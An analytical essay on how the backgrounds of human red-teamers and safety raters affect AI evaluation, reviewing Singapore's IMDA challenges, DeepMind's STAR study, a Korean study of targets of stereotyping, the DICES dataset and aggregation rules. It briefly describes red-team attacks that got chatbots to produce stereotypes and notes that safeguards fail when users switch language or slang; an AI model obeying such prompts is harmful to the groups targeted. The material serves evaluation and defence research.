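Usability specialists look for problems people will have using a piece of software. As in red-teaming, nobody has a full list of the problems. Researchers have often given the same software to several specialists and compared what they found. In *The Evaluator Effect* (2001), Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed 11 such studies. To measure agreement between two evaluators, they divided the number of problems both found by the number at least one found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies, even though the evaluators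 in each study used the same method on the same system.

This is good evidence for using more than one evaluator, but weaker evidence for choosing evaluators with different backgrounds. In the coverage model, two pharmacists with identical skills would agree on only about 22% of the failures they found, because each finds some by luck. A pharmacist and a counsellor would agree on about 5%. Low agreement can arise, then, even when evaluators have the same background. Hertzum and Jacobsen also attribute the disagreement to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem, so some of it was about whether a reported problem was real. A longer combined list may contain more false alarms as well as more real faults.

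Research on work teams is less encouraging about diversity. Lukas Wallrich, Victoria Opara and colleagues combined the results of 615 reports in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024). Teams that were more diverse in demographics, job background or ways of thinking performed slightly better on average, but all the correlations were below 0.1, which means each explains less than 1% of the variation in performance. The link was somewhat stronger for complex tasks and for tasks requiring creativity or innovation, and red-teaming often involves both.

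The average is too small to justify expecting much from diversity in general, but it does not contradict the coverage model. Most work teams have to agree on a plan and produce something together, and Hong and Page warned that teams with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. Attackers who search separately and pool their findings avoid much of that friction. The model also predicts a gain only from people who find different failures, and measuring a team's spread in age or job title may not show whether its members do.

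Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, likewise argue that the differences have to be relevant to the task, and red-teaming is one of the tasks they consider. In their view, different perspectives can improve answers to factual questions as well as to moral or political ones. They suggest that organisers can get the benefit of disagreement with fewer drawbacks by controlling who sees whose views and by asking people for their reasons as well as their verdicts.

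### Nine countries test the same models

Singapore's challenge on stereotypes comes closer to a test of mixed teams in AI red-teaming. Its organisers brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine countries to Singapore, and 308 people from seven countries took part online. The regulator that ran it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the results in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

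Before the attacks began, the specialists discussed nine categories of bias, starting from a benchmark for English speakers in the United States. Those from each country then picked the three kinds of bias that most concerned them at home. Of the nine countries, only Malaysia and Singapore produced the same list. India's list included caste, which was not among the nine categories. Only Vietnam's specialists chose age, and they were worried about prejudice against young people.

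An outsider would have struggled to notice some of the failures they found. One tester asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk man an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Singapore's specialists had already mentioned the stereotype of Indians as alcoholics in their discussions, but a tester who did not know the country would probably have missed it. The Thai team gave a model a false and insulting meaning for an idiom that describes somebody clever or experienced, and the model repeated it. In the coverage model, most English-speaking engineers would have had a pᵢⱼ close to zero for both failures.

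These cases show that people from different countries can find different failures, but not how much the mixture added to coverage, because the organisers did not have a single-country team test the same models for the same amount of time.

At the in-person event, annotators accepted 49.2% of the answers that testers flagged in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. For biases specific to one country, the figures were 44.3% and 77.3%. IMDA says the overall gap suggests that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills influenced the results.

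The raters may also have contributed to the gap. Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers, and an annotator from each country scored the answers in that country's language. An annotator who shares a tester's culture may be quicker to recognize an insult, or more willing to accept the tester's judgment. Since the percentages count only answers that a tester had flagged, they measure agreement between tester and annotator as well as the model's weakness.

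The team's members came from different countries but used fairly similar methods. The rules discouraged attempts of more than three prompts and gave the most points for succeeding with one, because IMDA wanted material for an automated benchmark. Of the successful attempts, 86.1% took a single prompt. All nine countries' teams would probably have missed a stereotype that emerges only over a long conversation. Each country also sent only about six people, which IMDA acknowledges was too few to represent the range of cultures and languages within a country. India's specialists, for example, tested Hindi, and the online event added Tamil.

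The regulator's next challenge tested for leaks of private data instead of stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) records over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. Language apparently still mattered. IMDA's staff warn in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards which seem robust in English can fail when users switch to another language or script, or use regional slang. If so, a team that tests only in English can miss leaks as well as insults.

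## Members of the targeted group as attackers and raters

Singapore's organisers had no comparison team, so they could not tell whether people targeted by a stereotype are better than others at exposing it. Google DeepMind built such a comparison into a red-team exercise in January 2024. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in *STAR* (SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming) and distinguish in-group evaluators, who belong to the group that an attack targets, from out-group evaluators, who do not.

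### How the study matched people to attacks

The laboratory recruited 313 residents of the United States. Of these, 225 attacked an unnamed language model in English and 286 served as raters or arbitrators, so at least 198 people did both, though nobody saw the same dialogue twice. They produced 8,360 dialogues averaging about 16 turns. The laboratory paid them for their time, at or above the local living wage, so they had no financial reason to rush.

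A program generated the instructions for each dialogue by filling in a template at random. They specified which rule the attacker should try to get the model to break, how forcefully to push, and what ordinary use of a chatbot to imitate, but the attacker chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, which could be an ethnic group, a gender, or a combination such as Asian women. By design, members of the targeted group made half of these attacks.

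Two raters then judged whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their judgements in writing. Normally both raters belonged to the targeted group, just as medical professionals rated the dialogues about medicine. The researchers also collected ratings from people outside the group for comparison. In-group members alone rated 59% of the dialogues about hate speech and stereotypes, out-group members alone rated 24%, and a mix of the two rated 17%.

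When two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the dialogue and both explanations, then gave a third rating. Most arbitrators agreed with something in each explanation and reached their own view. Many disputes were about what the rule meant, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it, or whether the model is to blame if the attacker tricked it.

### Raters differed, but attackers did not

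The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if group membership made no difference.

| Measure | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who marked hate speech dialogues as rule-breaking | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who marked stereotype dialogues as rule-breaking | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
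| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

In-group raters were clearly more likely to see a violation in the hate speech dialogues. For stereotypes, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Weidinger and colleagues also report rates for the two rules combined, but these are inconsistent. The in-group rate is 45% throughout, while the out-group rate is 30% in the text, 39% in a table and 38% in an appendix. A combined rate should lie between the rates for its two parts, and none of these does. The separate figures for each rule are safer to use.

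The written explanations suggest why the raters differed. In-group raters more often objected when the model alluded to their group indirectly or praised it with a "positive" stereotype. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more willing to excuse an answer because it included a disclaimer. They sometimes noticed faults that the in-group raters passed over.

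There are two reasons to treat the nine-point gap with some caution. The researchers compared proportions as if every rating were independent, but each rater judged many dialogues, so a few strict raters could widen the gap. They also told matched raters that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it because of their lived experience. If the out-group raters did not see this message, some of the gap may come from the message rather than from group membership.

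In-group attackers got the model to break the assigned rule slightly less often than out-group attackers did, but got it to break at least one rule slightly more often. Neither difference is statistically significant. Weidinger and colleagues had expected in-group attackers to produce more realistic attacks because they would know the stereotypes about their own group better. The attackers' success rates do not support the idea that this knowledge makes attacks succeed more often.

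But the test did not measure much of what in-group attackers might contribute. The instructions named the target group, so out-group attackers did not have to think of it themselves. Two attackers with the same success rate may also find different failures, like the pharmacist and the counsellor in the coverage model. To learn whether in-group attackers improve coverage, the researchers would have had to compare the failures found by in-group and out-group attackers.

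Targets were assigned at random, and the model was no more likely to fail when the target belonged to one ethnic group or gender rather than another. However, it was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, which a test that looked at ethnicity and gender separately would have missed. The evidence for other groups is thin because the laboratory could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it had planned. Non-binary people made up 1.9% of the participants, or about six people.

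### What a higher flagging rate proves

It is tempting to conclude that in-group raters are more accurate because they flag more hate speech. But a rater's flagging rate combines correct judgements with false alarms:

flagging rate = (share of dialogues that break the rule × share of those flagged) + (share that do not × share of those flagged)

Suppose that 45 of 100 dialogues really break the rule. The same flagging rates, 50% and 41%, can then arise in opposite ways.

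| Case | Rater | Violations flagged (of 45) | False alarms (of 55) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In-group | 43 | 7 | 91 |
| A | Out-group | 35 | 6 | 84 |
| B | In-group | 40 | 10 | 85 |
| B | Out-group | 40 | 1 | 94 |

In-group raters may catch insults that out-group raters miss, or they may catch the same number and raise more false alarms. The researchers' percentages fit either explanation because they had no independent list of which dialogues broke the rule.

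*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) hypothesizes that in-group raters protect their group by flagging doubtful cases, while out-group raters overlook subtle ones. It tested this on AI models playing both kinds of rater, which is weak evidence about people.

Out-group raters are not a neutral standard either. According to *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), novice raters flagged less hate speech against groups they thought of as less competent. If DeepMind's out-group raters held similar stereotypes, their lower rate would partly reflect prejudice.

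Weidinger and colleagues also argue that the people an insult is aimed at have the strongest claim to decide whether it is insulting. On this view, in-group ratings are correct by definition, and the gap between them and other raters' ratings shows how much the other raters miss. Flagging rates can't confirm or refute this argument because it is about who has the authority to judge.

Larger and newer studies suggest that membership has a modest effect. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) analysed about 136,000 labels of social media posts by some 8,000 people. In some groups, but not all, people were more sensitive to hate against their own group, though only mildly. This study also had no answer key, so it could measure how groups differ but not which one is right.

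*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) asked 104 people to rate the harm in posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half were recruited for their direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated. These raters felt the posts were more relevant to them, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other half (p = 0.61). The posts were deliberately ambiguous and contained no slurs, and the sample was small, so a gap like DeepMind's could have gone undetected.

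A short conversation beforehand about the rater's own life did change the ratings. The average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5 among people who had this conversation and 2.78 among those who did not. The difference was larger among raters whom the researchers had not recruited for their experience. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, but Munir and colleagues argue against this because agreement among the raters fell, and a shared guess should have raised it. If they are right, a commissioner who recruits in-group raters and then hurries them through a form may get little benefit from their experience. The result also makes it more plausible that DeepMind's message to its matched raters affected their judgements.

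### Topics in four sets of dialogues

Weidinger and colleagues also compared what different red teams discussed. They took up to 4,000 dialogues each from their own exercise, Anthropic's 2022 red team and the 2023 event at DEF CON, along with real conversations in which users had complained about a model's answer. Software grouped similar dialogues into 20 topics, which reviewers then labelled. In the table, "bias and hate" is the total for the three topics about prejudice against groups. The last column applies the effective-number formula from the previous section to the researchers' counts, so 20 would mean the dialogues were spread evenly across all topics.

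| Dialogues | Most common topic | Bias and hate | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gender and race bias, especially about women (25%) | 51% | 7.4 |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts (21%) | 15% | 8.3 |
| DEF CON | Refusals and how AI is trained (18%) | 7% | 10.3 |
| User complaints | Advice and recommendations (30%) | 6% | 7.3 |

DeepMind's instructions evidently led the attackers to concentrate on the prejudices that the laboratory wanted to test, but this does not show that the attacks were broad. In the text, Weidinger and colleagues describe their dialogues as less clustered than the others, but in a caption they call the clustering similar. By the effective number, their set is the most concentrated of the three red-team sets, although dividing the dialogues into topics differently could change the order.

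All three red teams also missed much of what real users complained about. Software and image analysis accounted for 426 of the 3,165 complaints but only 12 of more than 11,600 red-team dialogues. Practical limits explain part of this gap. DeepMind's attackers, for example, could not upload documents.

This comparison cannot show what difference the attackers' backgrounds made, because the exercises also differed in their models, rules and instructions. For example, many of the DEF CON dialogues were about mathematics, the subject of one of that event's preset challenges. Instructions can change results even when the attacker stays the same. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested one AI attacker with 45 versions of its instructions, based on those from real exercises. The attacker's success rate varied with the instructions' length,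 their level of detail and whether they included examples.

### Korean graduates test for prejudice against themselves

DeepMind's instructions covered only ethnicity and gender, as Americans commonly classify them. A list of harms written in the United States would probably omit the prejudice many South Koreans hold against graduates of *jibangdae*, universities outside the Seoul area. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, asked 20 *jibangdae* students and graduates to test for this prejudice.

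Each participant had 45 minutes to get prejudiced answers from a commercial chatbot of their choice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Their 63% success rate is hard to compare with the 26% rate for DeepMind's in-group attackers, because the Korean participants chose the chatbot, had optional templates and rated their own attacks.

The participants drew on incidents they had experienced or heard about, and several thought an outsider could not have asked such searching questions. They also objected to answers that an outsider might have accepted. Some chatbots described discrimination against regional graduates as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants consistently rated these answers as harmful because they treated an injustice as something that could not be changed.

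Kim and colleagues did not give the same task to graduates of Seoul universities, so they cannot show that in-group attackers did better than outsiders would have. Their conclusion that the participants showed unique expertise goes further than the design allows. They call for direct comparisons of how well in-group and out-group evaluators perform and how much the work burdens them. DeepMind's inconclusive result therefore remains the more direct evidence about attackers.

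Participants in the study completed psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. The study reports changes as Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Distress rose by 1.08 and negative emotions by 1.00, both large effects. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities (d = 0.71).

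Collective self-esteem, which is how people regard the groups they belong to and how they believe others regard those groups, fell by 0.47. The evidence for this fall is weaker because the p-value was 0.049 and the study tested several outcomes. Individual self-esteem did not change significantly, though 20 people are too few to rule out a small decline.

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The reactions included a pounding heart, shame and, in one case, passively accepting what the chatbot said about people like them. One participant found the insults hard to dismiss because the chatbot had learned from so many people: "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

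Yet most participants said they would do it again, and 14 wanted more time. In interviews they described pride in a successful attack, relief when the chatbot refused to insult them, and a sense of having protected others. Many felt they had changed from passive users of AI into people who could challenge it. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a gain in agency and suggest that it may help explain why individual self-esteem held steady.

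This part of the evidence is weaker. The researchers measured distress before and after the task but did not do the same for agency. The participants had volunteered after reading a warning about offensive content, so they may have been more inclined than most to find the work worthwhile. The study also had no control group, so it does not show whether testing a chatbot for prejudice against somebody else would have been just as upsetting. The researchers did not follow the participants for long enough to learn how soon the distress faded.

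### Who bears the cost

A red team that matches evaluators to targets gives attacks on a group to the people those attacks can hurt most. If the groups on the team differ in size, each member of a smaller group also gets more of this work. About 55% of DeepMind's participants were white and 7% were Asian. If DeepMind had spread its attacks evenly over ethnic groups and used only in-group raters, each Asian rater would have judged more than seven times as many attacks on their own group as each white rater. Recruiting more people from small groups would reduce the burden on each of them, but DeepMind had trouble finding them.

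Inside companies, the burden may fall on a few employees. Gillespie and colleagues raise the possibility that firms rely unfairly on minority staff to make up for a lack of diversity, and that these employees may not be able to refuse. Outside experts may receive credits for the company's models, or only prestige, instead of money.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) heard about this dilemma from people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI. One red-teamer did not want a team "full of white guys" but warned that repeated exposure to insults about oneself could have lasting effects. The study describes guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and reports that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model misbehave. It cannot show how common such effects are among red-teamers, because only nine of the 67 people surveyed and seven of the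 22 interviewed did red-teaming.

Content moderators suffer from similar exposure, but an attacker also helps create the material, often while playing an abuser. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this active role adds to the harm. They cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew the character was not real. The response was weaker when they communicated with the character only by text, as red-teamers usually do with a chatbot.

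The harms and benefits of using in-group attackers therefore differ from those of using in-group raters. DeepMind found a difference among raters, at least for hate speech, but none among attackers, and the Korean study shows that making a chatbot insult one's own group can be distressing. A commissioner could ask members of a group which stereotypes to test and have them rate a sample of the results, leaving most of the attacks to other people. Members would still read the insults but would not have to provoke them. However, many of the Korean participants found a sense of purpose in that part of the work, which is a reason to offer people the choice.

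### Protections

Kim and colleagues planned their safeguards with a counselling psychologist. They warned applicants about offensive content, screened them for symptoms of trauma, and reviewed the risks again before each session. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress and could stop the session. Participants could also stop and still receive the full $38 payment. Afterwards, participants had a break with a guided breathing exercise, an interview, and a debriefing that presented discomfort as normal. They also received contact details for free counselling.

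Screening protects people but also changes who is on the team. In this exercise, it excluded seven applicants with signs of hyperarousal, a trauma symptom that can include poor sleep and constant watchfulness. If prejudice had caused some of these symptoms, the team lost people who knew the worst effects of prejudice firsthand. They could still have advised on what to test without attacking the chatbot themselves.

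DeepMind's exercise was much larger and had simpler protections: rest breaks, the option to skip tasks, and pay that did not depend on output. Pendse and colleagues propose additional measures borrowed from other professions. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character after a performance, and red-teamers could do the same after playing an extremist. Managers could vary people's assignments, as some social work agencies do. Red-teamers from different companies could also support one another, since their confidentiality agreements may stop them from discussing the faults they find but not how the work makes them feel. These ideas are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from other jobs.

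Offering help is not enough if people cannot or will not use it. All the workers Zhang and colleagues surveyed had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. After the DEF CON event, the organisers said that nobody had visited the on-call therapists, and cited this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that stigma, job insecurity and performance targets can keep people from seeking help they need. The same caution applies to the Korean study, in which no participant reported lasting distress or asked for a referral.

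Employers could monitor red-teamers' wellbeing instead of waiting for them to ask for help. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can turn into workplace surveillance, and that finding serious harm may increase a company's legal liability. Kim and colleagues, who had a psychologist's help and only 20 participants, acknowledge that their methods would be hard to use on an industrial scale. They also applied all the safeguards together, so they cannot tell which ones worked.

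## How raters disagree and what a majority vote hides

Two raters may disagree about a chatbot's answer because one of them made a mistake, they read the instructions differently, or their values or experience differ. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes because each needs a different remedy. Training can reduce mistakes, and clearer instructions can reduce misreadings. If careful raters understand the instructions the same way and still disagree, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. The usual practice is to take a majority vote, which treats all three causes alike.

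Suppose a user asks the pharmacy chatbot how many sleeping tablets are dangerous, and it replies with a number and the details of a crisis line. One rater, in a hurry, clicks "safe" without reading the reply. Another marks it unsafe because the question alarmed her, although she was told to judge only the reply. A paramedic marks it unsafe because he thinks a chatbot should never give the number, while a carer marks it safe because she thinks people need the number to avoid accidents. The vote is split two to two, but only the paramedic and the carer disagree about whether the reply is safe.

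The causes of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. If the instructions forbid "offensive language", raters may disagree about a history lesson that quotes a slur, and whoever clarifies the instructions has to make a value judgement. Even the word "harmful" is ambiguous. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked people to score AI-generated images separately for harm to themselves and harm to others. Their agreement score was 0.66 out of 1 for harm to others and 0.57 for harm to themselves.

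### The DICES ratings

Studying these causes takes many ratings of the same conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) that most rating tasks use only three to five people. For the part of the dataset they describe most fully, they recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and any "yes" made the overall verdict "unsafe".

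The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Safety experts at the company had also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts may have been stricter than the raters, or they may have applied the rating guidelines more accurately because they write them.

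Aroyo and colleagues admit they need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from error. In a related analysis of the data, researchers treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign of poor work. They checked flagged raters by hand before removing them, but this screening can still exclude careful people with uncommon views.

Oesterling and colleagues used the DICES ratings to infer each rater's working definition of "unsafe". An AI model marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a false claim or a chatbot changing the subject. A program then searched for a short set of rules that would reproduce a rater's verdicts. One rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if the user states a falsehood and the chatbot replies kindly and changes the subject. The researchers compared each rater's rules with rules derived from the experts' labels.

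Some raters apparently judged what the user said instead of the chatbot's reply, which the researchers count as a mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The guidelines were unclear about both cases. The researchers attribute some differences between groups to values. When a user argued that the Earth is flat, for example, the chatbot responded warmly and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

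The method is better at showing where raters differ than why. A rater who flags a friendly reply to a racist may have misread the task, or may believe that chatbots should not be friendly to racists. A commissioner could use the inferred rules to choose which raters to interview, but would still need to interview them to learn their reasons. The researchers tested the method's accuracy on individual AI raters and on the human-made labels supplied with two other datasets. It predicted about 90% of the human-made labels correctly in one dataset and about 76% in the other, but these tests do not show how well it works for an individual person. The researchers also describe the data as coming from all 123 raters, which suggests that they kept the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed.

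### Estimating the effect of a group

If one group of raters flags more conversations than another, the reason may be that the group is stricter, that it happens to include a few very strict people, or that its members saw worse conversations. A multilevel model estimates these influences together. In its simplest form:

rating = overall average + group effect + rater's own strictness + conversation's severity + remainder

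The model treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, so a thousand ratings from five people give a lot of information about those five but little about their group. DeepMind's comparison of in-group and out-group raters did not account for this.

To estimate how much group membership explains, researchers fit the model with and without the group effect and compare how much the raters' strictness varies. If adding the group effect lowers the variance from 1.00 to 0.95, group membership accounts for 5% of the lasting differences between raters. Researchers can also let the effect of one characteristic depend on another, or on the content of the conversation.

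*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) applied such models to about 101,000 DICES ratings of 1,340 conversations, made by 252 people in the United States and India. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for the lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Sixteen of 23 Black raters (70%) called this unsafe, compared with nine of 25 White raters (36%). Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so it doesn't show how large the gap typically is.

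Across all the conversations, ethnicity made little clear difference by itself, but combinations of characteristics mattered more. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either sex. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for harmless conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by 11 points.

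Several of these estimates are uncertain. Only ten raters were Indigenous. Indigenous raters without a college education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to say "unsafe", but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so they could be less likely to say it. The paper also contradicts itself about age, reporting in one place that older people gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger people gave more "unsafe" ones.

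Demographics and the phase of data collection together accounted for 28% of the variation in ratings in this study. Homan and colleagues found that phase made the largest difference, and the phases differed in their conversations as well as their raters, so the 28% can't be attributed to demographics alone. A model with no demographic information, only a separate adjustment for each rater and conversation, accounted for 59% of the variation. Adding demographics and phase raised this to 60%.

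In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for a broader pattern across safety datasets, but found only eight that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. These datasets covered chatbot conversations, social media posts and AI-generated images. Age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity significantly improved the fit of their statistical model in six of the eight. So did a rater's cultural zone, which the researchers assigned by country with the help of a worldwide survey of values. On average, accounting for demographics reduced the variance between raters by 5.25%, and accounting for cultural zones reduced it by 5.08%. These effects are small, and most of the differences between raters lie within groups.

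Raters can disagree widely about particular items even when the average effect is small. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four cultural groups and looked for items that most people in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. About 10% of items met this test. For example, all five raters from more traditional countries objected to a post attacking the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the eight from more secular countries did.

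The 10% figure depends heavily on a lenient threshold. The researchers accepted groups with as few as three raters and required only a probability above 50% that one group, and no other, would find the item unsafe. If two of three raters in a group say "unsafe", their formula gives a 69% chance that most of the group would agree. So two votes can be enough to flag an item if the other groups clearly consider it safe. When the researchers raised the required probability to 70%, which two votes out of three cannot reach, the share of items flagged fell to about 3%.

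### Studies in which groups explain little

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found weaker evidence of demographic effects in *Who and What?*, which used four datasets of harmful online language. In two of them, with 262 and 1,385 raters, no demographic characteristic had a reliable effect by itself once the model allowed for each rater's own strictness. Earlier researchers had reported demographic effects in the smaller dataset, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the earlier model did not allow for strictness.

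Some combinations did matter. Among conservatives, for instance, older people rated posts as less hateful than younger people did, while among liberals the reverse was true. To test whether such effects would recur with new raters, the researchers split the 4,309 raters of a third dataset into two similar halves. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so an effect that did not appear may still exist. But a commissioner who finds a striking difference in one panel has good reason to check it in another.

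In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help predict an individual's ratings. They trained a program to predict how 5,002 Americans would rate the toxicity of online comments. Adding people's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and sorting the same people into random groups worked just as well. The program had already been trained on each person's other ratings, about 22 on average, so the result shows that demographics add little when a person's record is available. It does not rule out differences between groups' average ratings. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how Americans judge the harm in prompts, predictions tailored to individuals also beat predictions of a consensus.

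The largest panel to show similar choices across groups judged everyday dilemmas rather than safety. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people what somebody should do in dilemmas such as whether to confront a colleague who spreads lies. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas. Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere all favoured the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Men favoured it 43% of the time and women 41%. The largest gap between age groups was also on empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 chose that action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

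This is useful evidence against assuming demographic differences in every kind of judgement. But most raters were American or British, and the researchers report no significance tests for the comparisons. The averages could also hide disagreements. Two groups could each choose the empathetic action 42% of the time but in different dilemmas, just as two groups of safety raters could flag the same number of outputs but not the same ones.

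### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's view or behaviour from the average for their group. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example that white raters are on average more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, which does not mean every white rater does. A commissioner makes this mistake by hiring one woman and treating her ratings as the view of women.

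Suppose 250 people rate a reply in which the pharmacy chatbot, asked about laxatives, congratulates the user on losing weight quickly. Thirty of them (12%) have had an eating disorder. Of these, 24 (80%) call the reply unsafe, as do 66 (30%) of the other 220. If the company assumed that everyone who has had an eating disorder finds the reply unsafe, it would be wrong about six of the 30. It would be wrong more often if it assumed that everyone who calls the reply unsafe has had an eating disorder, since 66 of those 90 people (73%) have not.

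The example also shows why group membership can matter even if it explains little of the overall variation. The two groups differ by 50 percentage points, but membership accounts for only 11% of the variance in the 250 verdicts, because one group is small and people disagree within both. The low percentages in the studies of demographics are therefore compatible with large gaps between groups on particular outputs.

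### Four ways to reach a verdict

The laxative reply counts as safe under a majority vote because only 90 of the 250 raters (36%) object. Even if all 30 raters who had had an eating disorder objected, the total would reach only 38%. If each group objected at its original rate, people who had had an eating disorder would have to make up more than 40% of the panel to change the verdict. The company could therefore recruit a varied panel and still lose most of the benefit by using a majority vote. Oesterling and colleagues found the same problem in DICES, where most demographic groups flagged some conversations that the majority called safe.

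A larger panel with the same makeup would only make the "safe" verdict more certain, while a small panel's verdict depends partly on luck. If the company draws five raters at random from this population, there is a 53% chance that none of them has had an eating disorder and a 25% chance that the majority says "unsafe". Choosing raters from the relevant group solves only part of this problem. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, three bilingual raters from the country concerned judge each response. They may know the local context, but three people are too few to show much about how opinion in that country is divided.

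Publishing both percentages, 80% and 30%, with the number of raters in each group would preserve the disagreement, but the company would still have to decide whether to change the reply. Small groups also give imprecise results. If 24 of 30 members say "unsafe", the 95% confidence interval for the group's true rate is about 63% to 90%, compared with about 38% to 96% if four of five do. Dividing raters by several characteristics at once quickly produces groups that small and may make individuals identifiable. Homan and colleagues merged some small ethnic categories to protect anonymity, which also obscured differences within the merged categories.

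A worst-off-group rule labels an output unsafe if more than half of the raters in any group call it unsafe. This rule would catch the laxative reply, but with few raters per group it would also flag many outputs by chance. The table compares the laxative reply with an output that 30% of people in every group would call unsafe. Flagging the second output is a false alarm because no group has a majority against it.

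| Raters per group | Chance of catching the laxative reply through the affected group | Chance of a false alarm with one group | Chance of a false alarm with ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 91% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 83% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 0.6% | 6% |

Recruiting 30 raters from each of ten groups requires 300 raters per output, which few commissioners could afford. A cheaper method is to start with three raters per group and recruit 30 new ones only from groups where at least two of the three object. For the output in the false-alarm columns, this takes about 95 raters on average and cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 1%. With this method, the company would miss the laxative reply about 10% of the time.

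The rule also lets the strictest group set the standard for everyone, and adding raters cannot fix that. If most people in one group object to any criticism of their church, the chatbot must avoid such criticism with all users. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this approach can lead to censorship and needless refusals, and suggest adapting a model to the place where people use it. That may work for differences between countries, but not for differences between people who use the same pharmacy website, such as those who have and have not had eating disorders.

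An arbitrator reads the output and the raters' reasons before deciding, which can expose a mistake or misreading that would go uncorrected in a vote. But an output reaches the arbitrator only if the first raters disagree. If two people drawn at random from the panel rate the laxative reply, there is a 41% chance that both call it safe and no arbitrator reviews it.

The choice of arbitrator also matters. If the arbitrator is another random member of the panel and follows their own first impression, the reply has about a 30% chance of an "unsafe" verdict, the same as with a majority vote of three. If the arbitrator has had an eating disorder, the chance rises to about 50%. An expert might be stricter still, since the experts in DICES called many conversations unsafe that the crowd had passed. Arbitration improves on a vote only if the arbitrator weighs the raters' reasons, and a written explanation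 of the decision would let others check whether that happened.

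## Standpoint theory and the case for diverse evaluators

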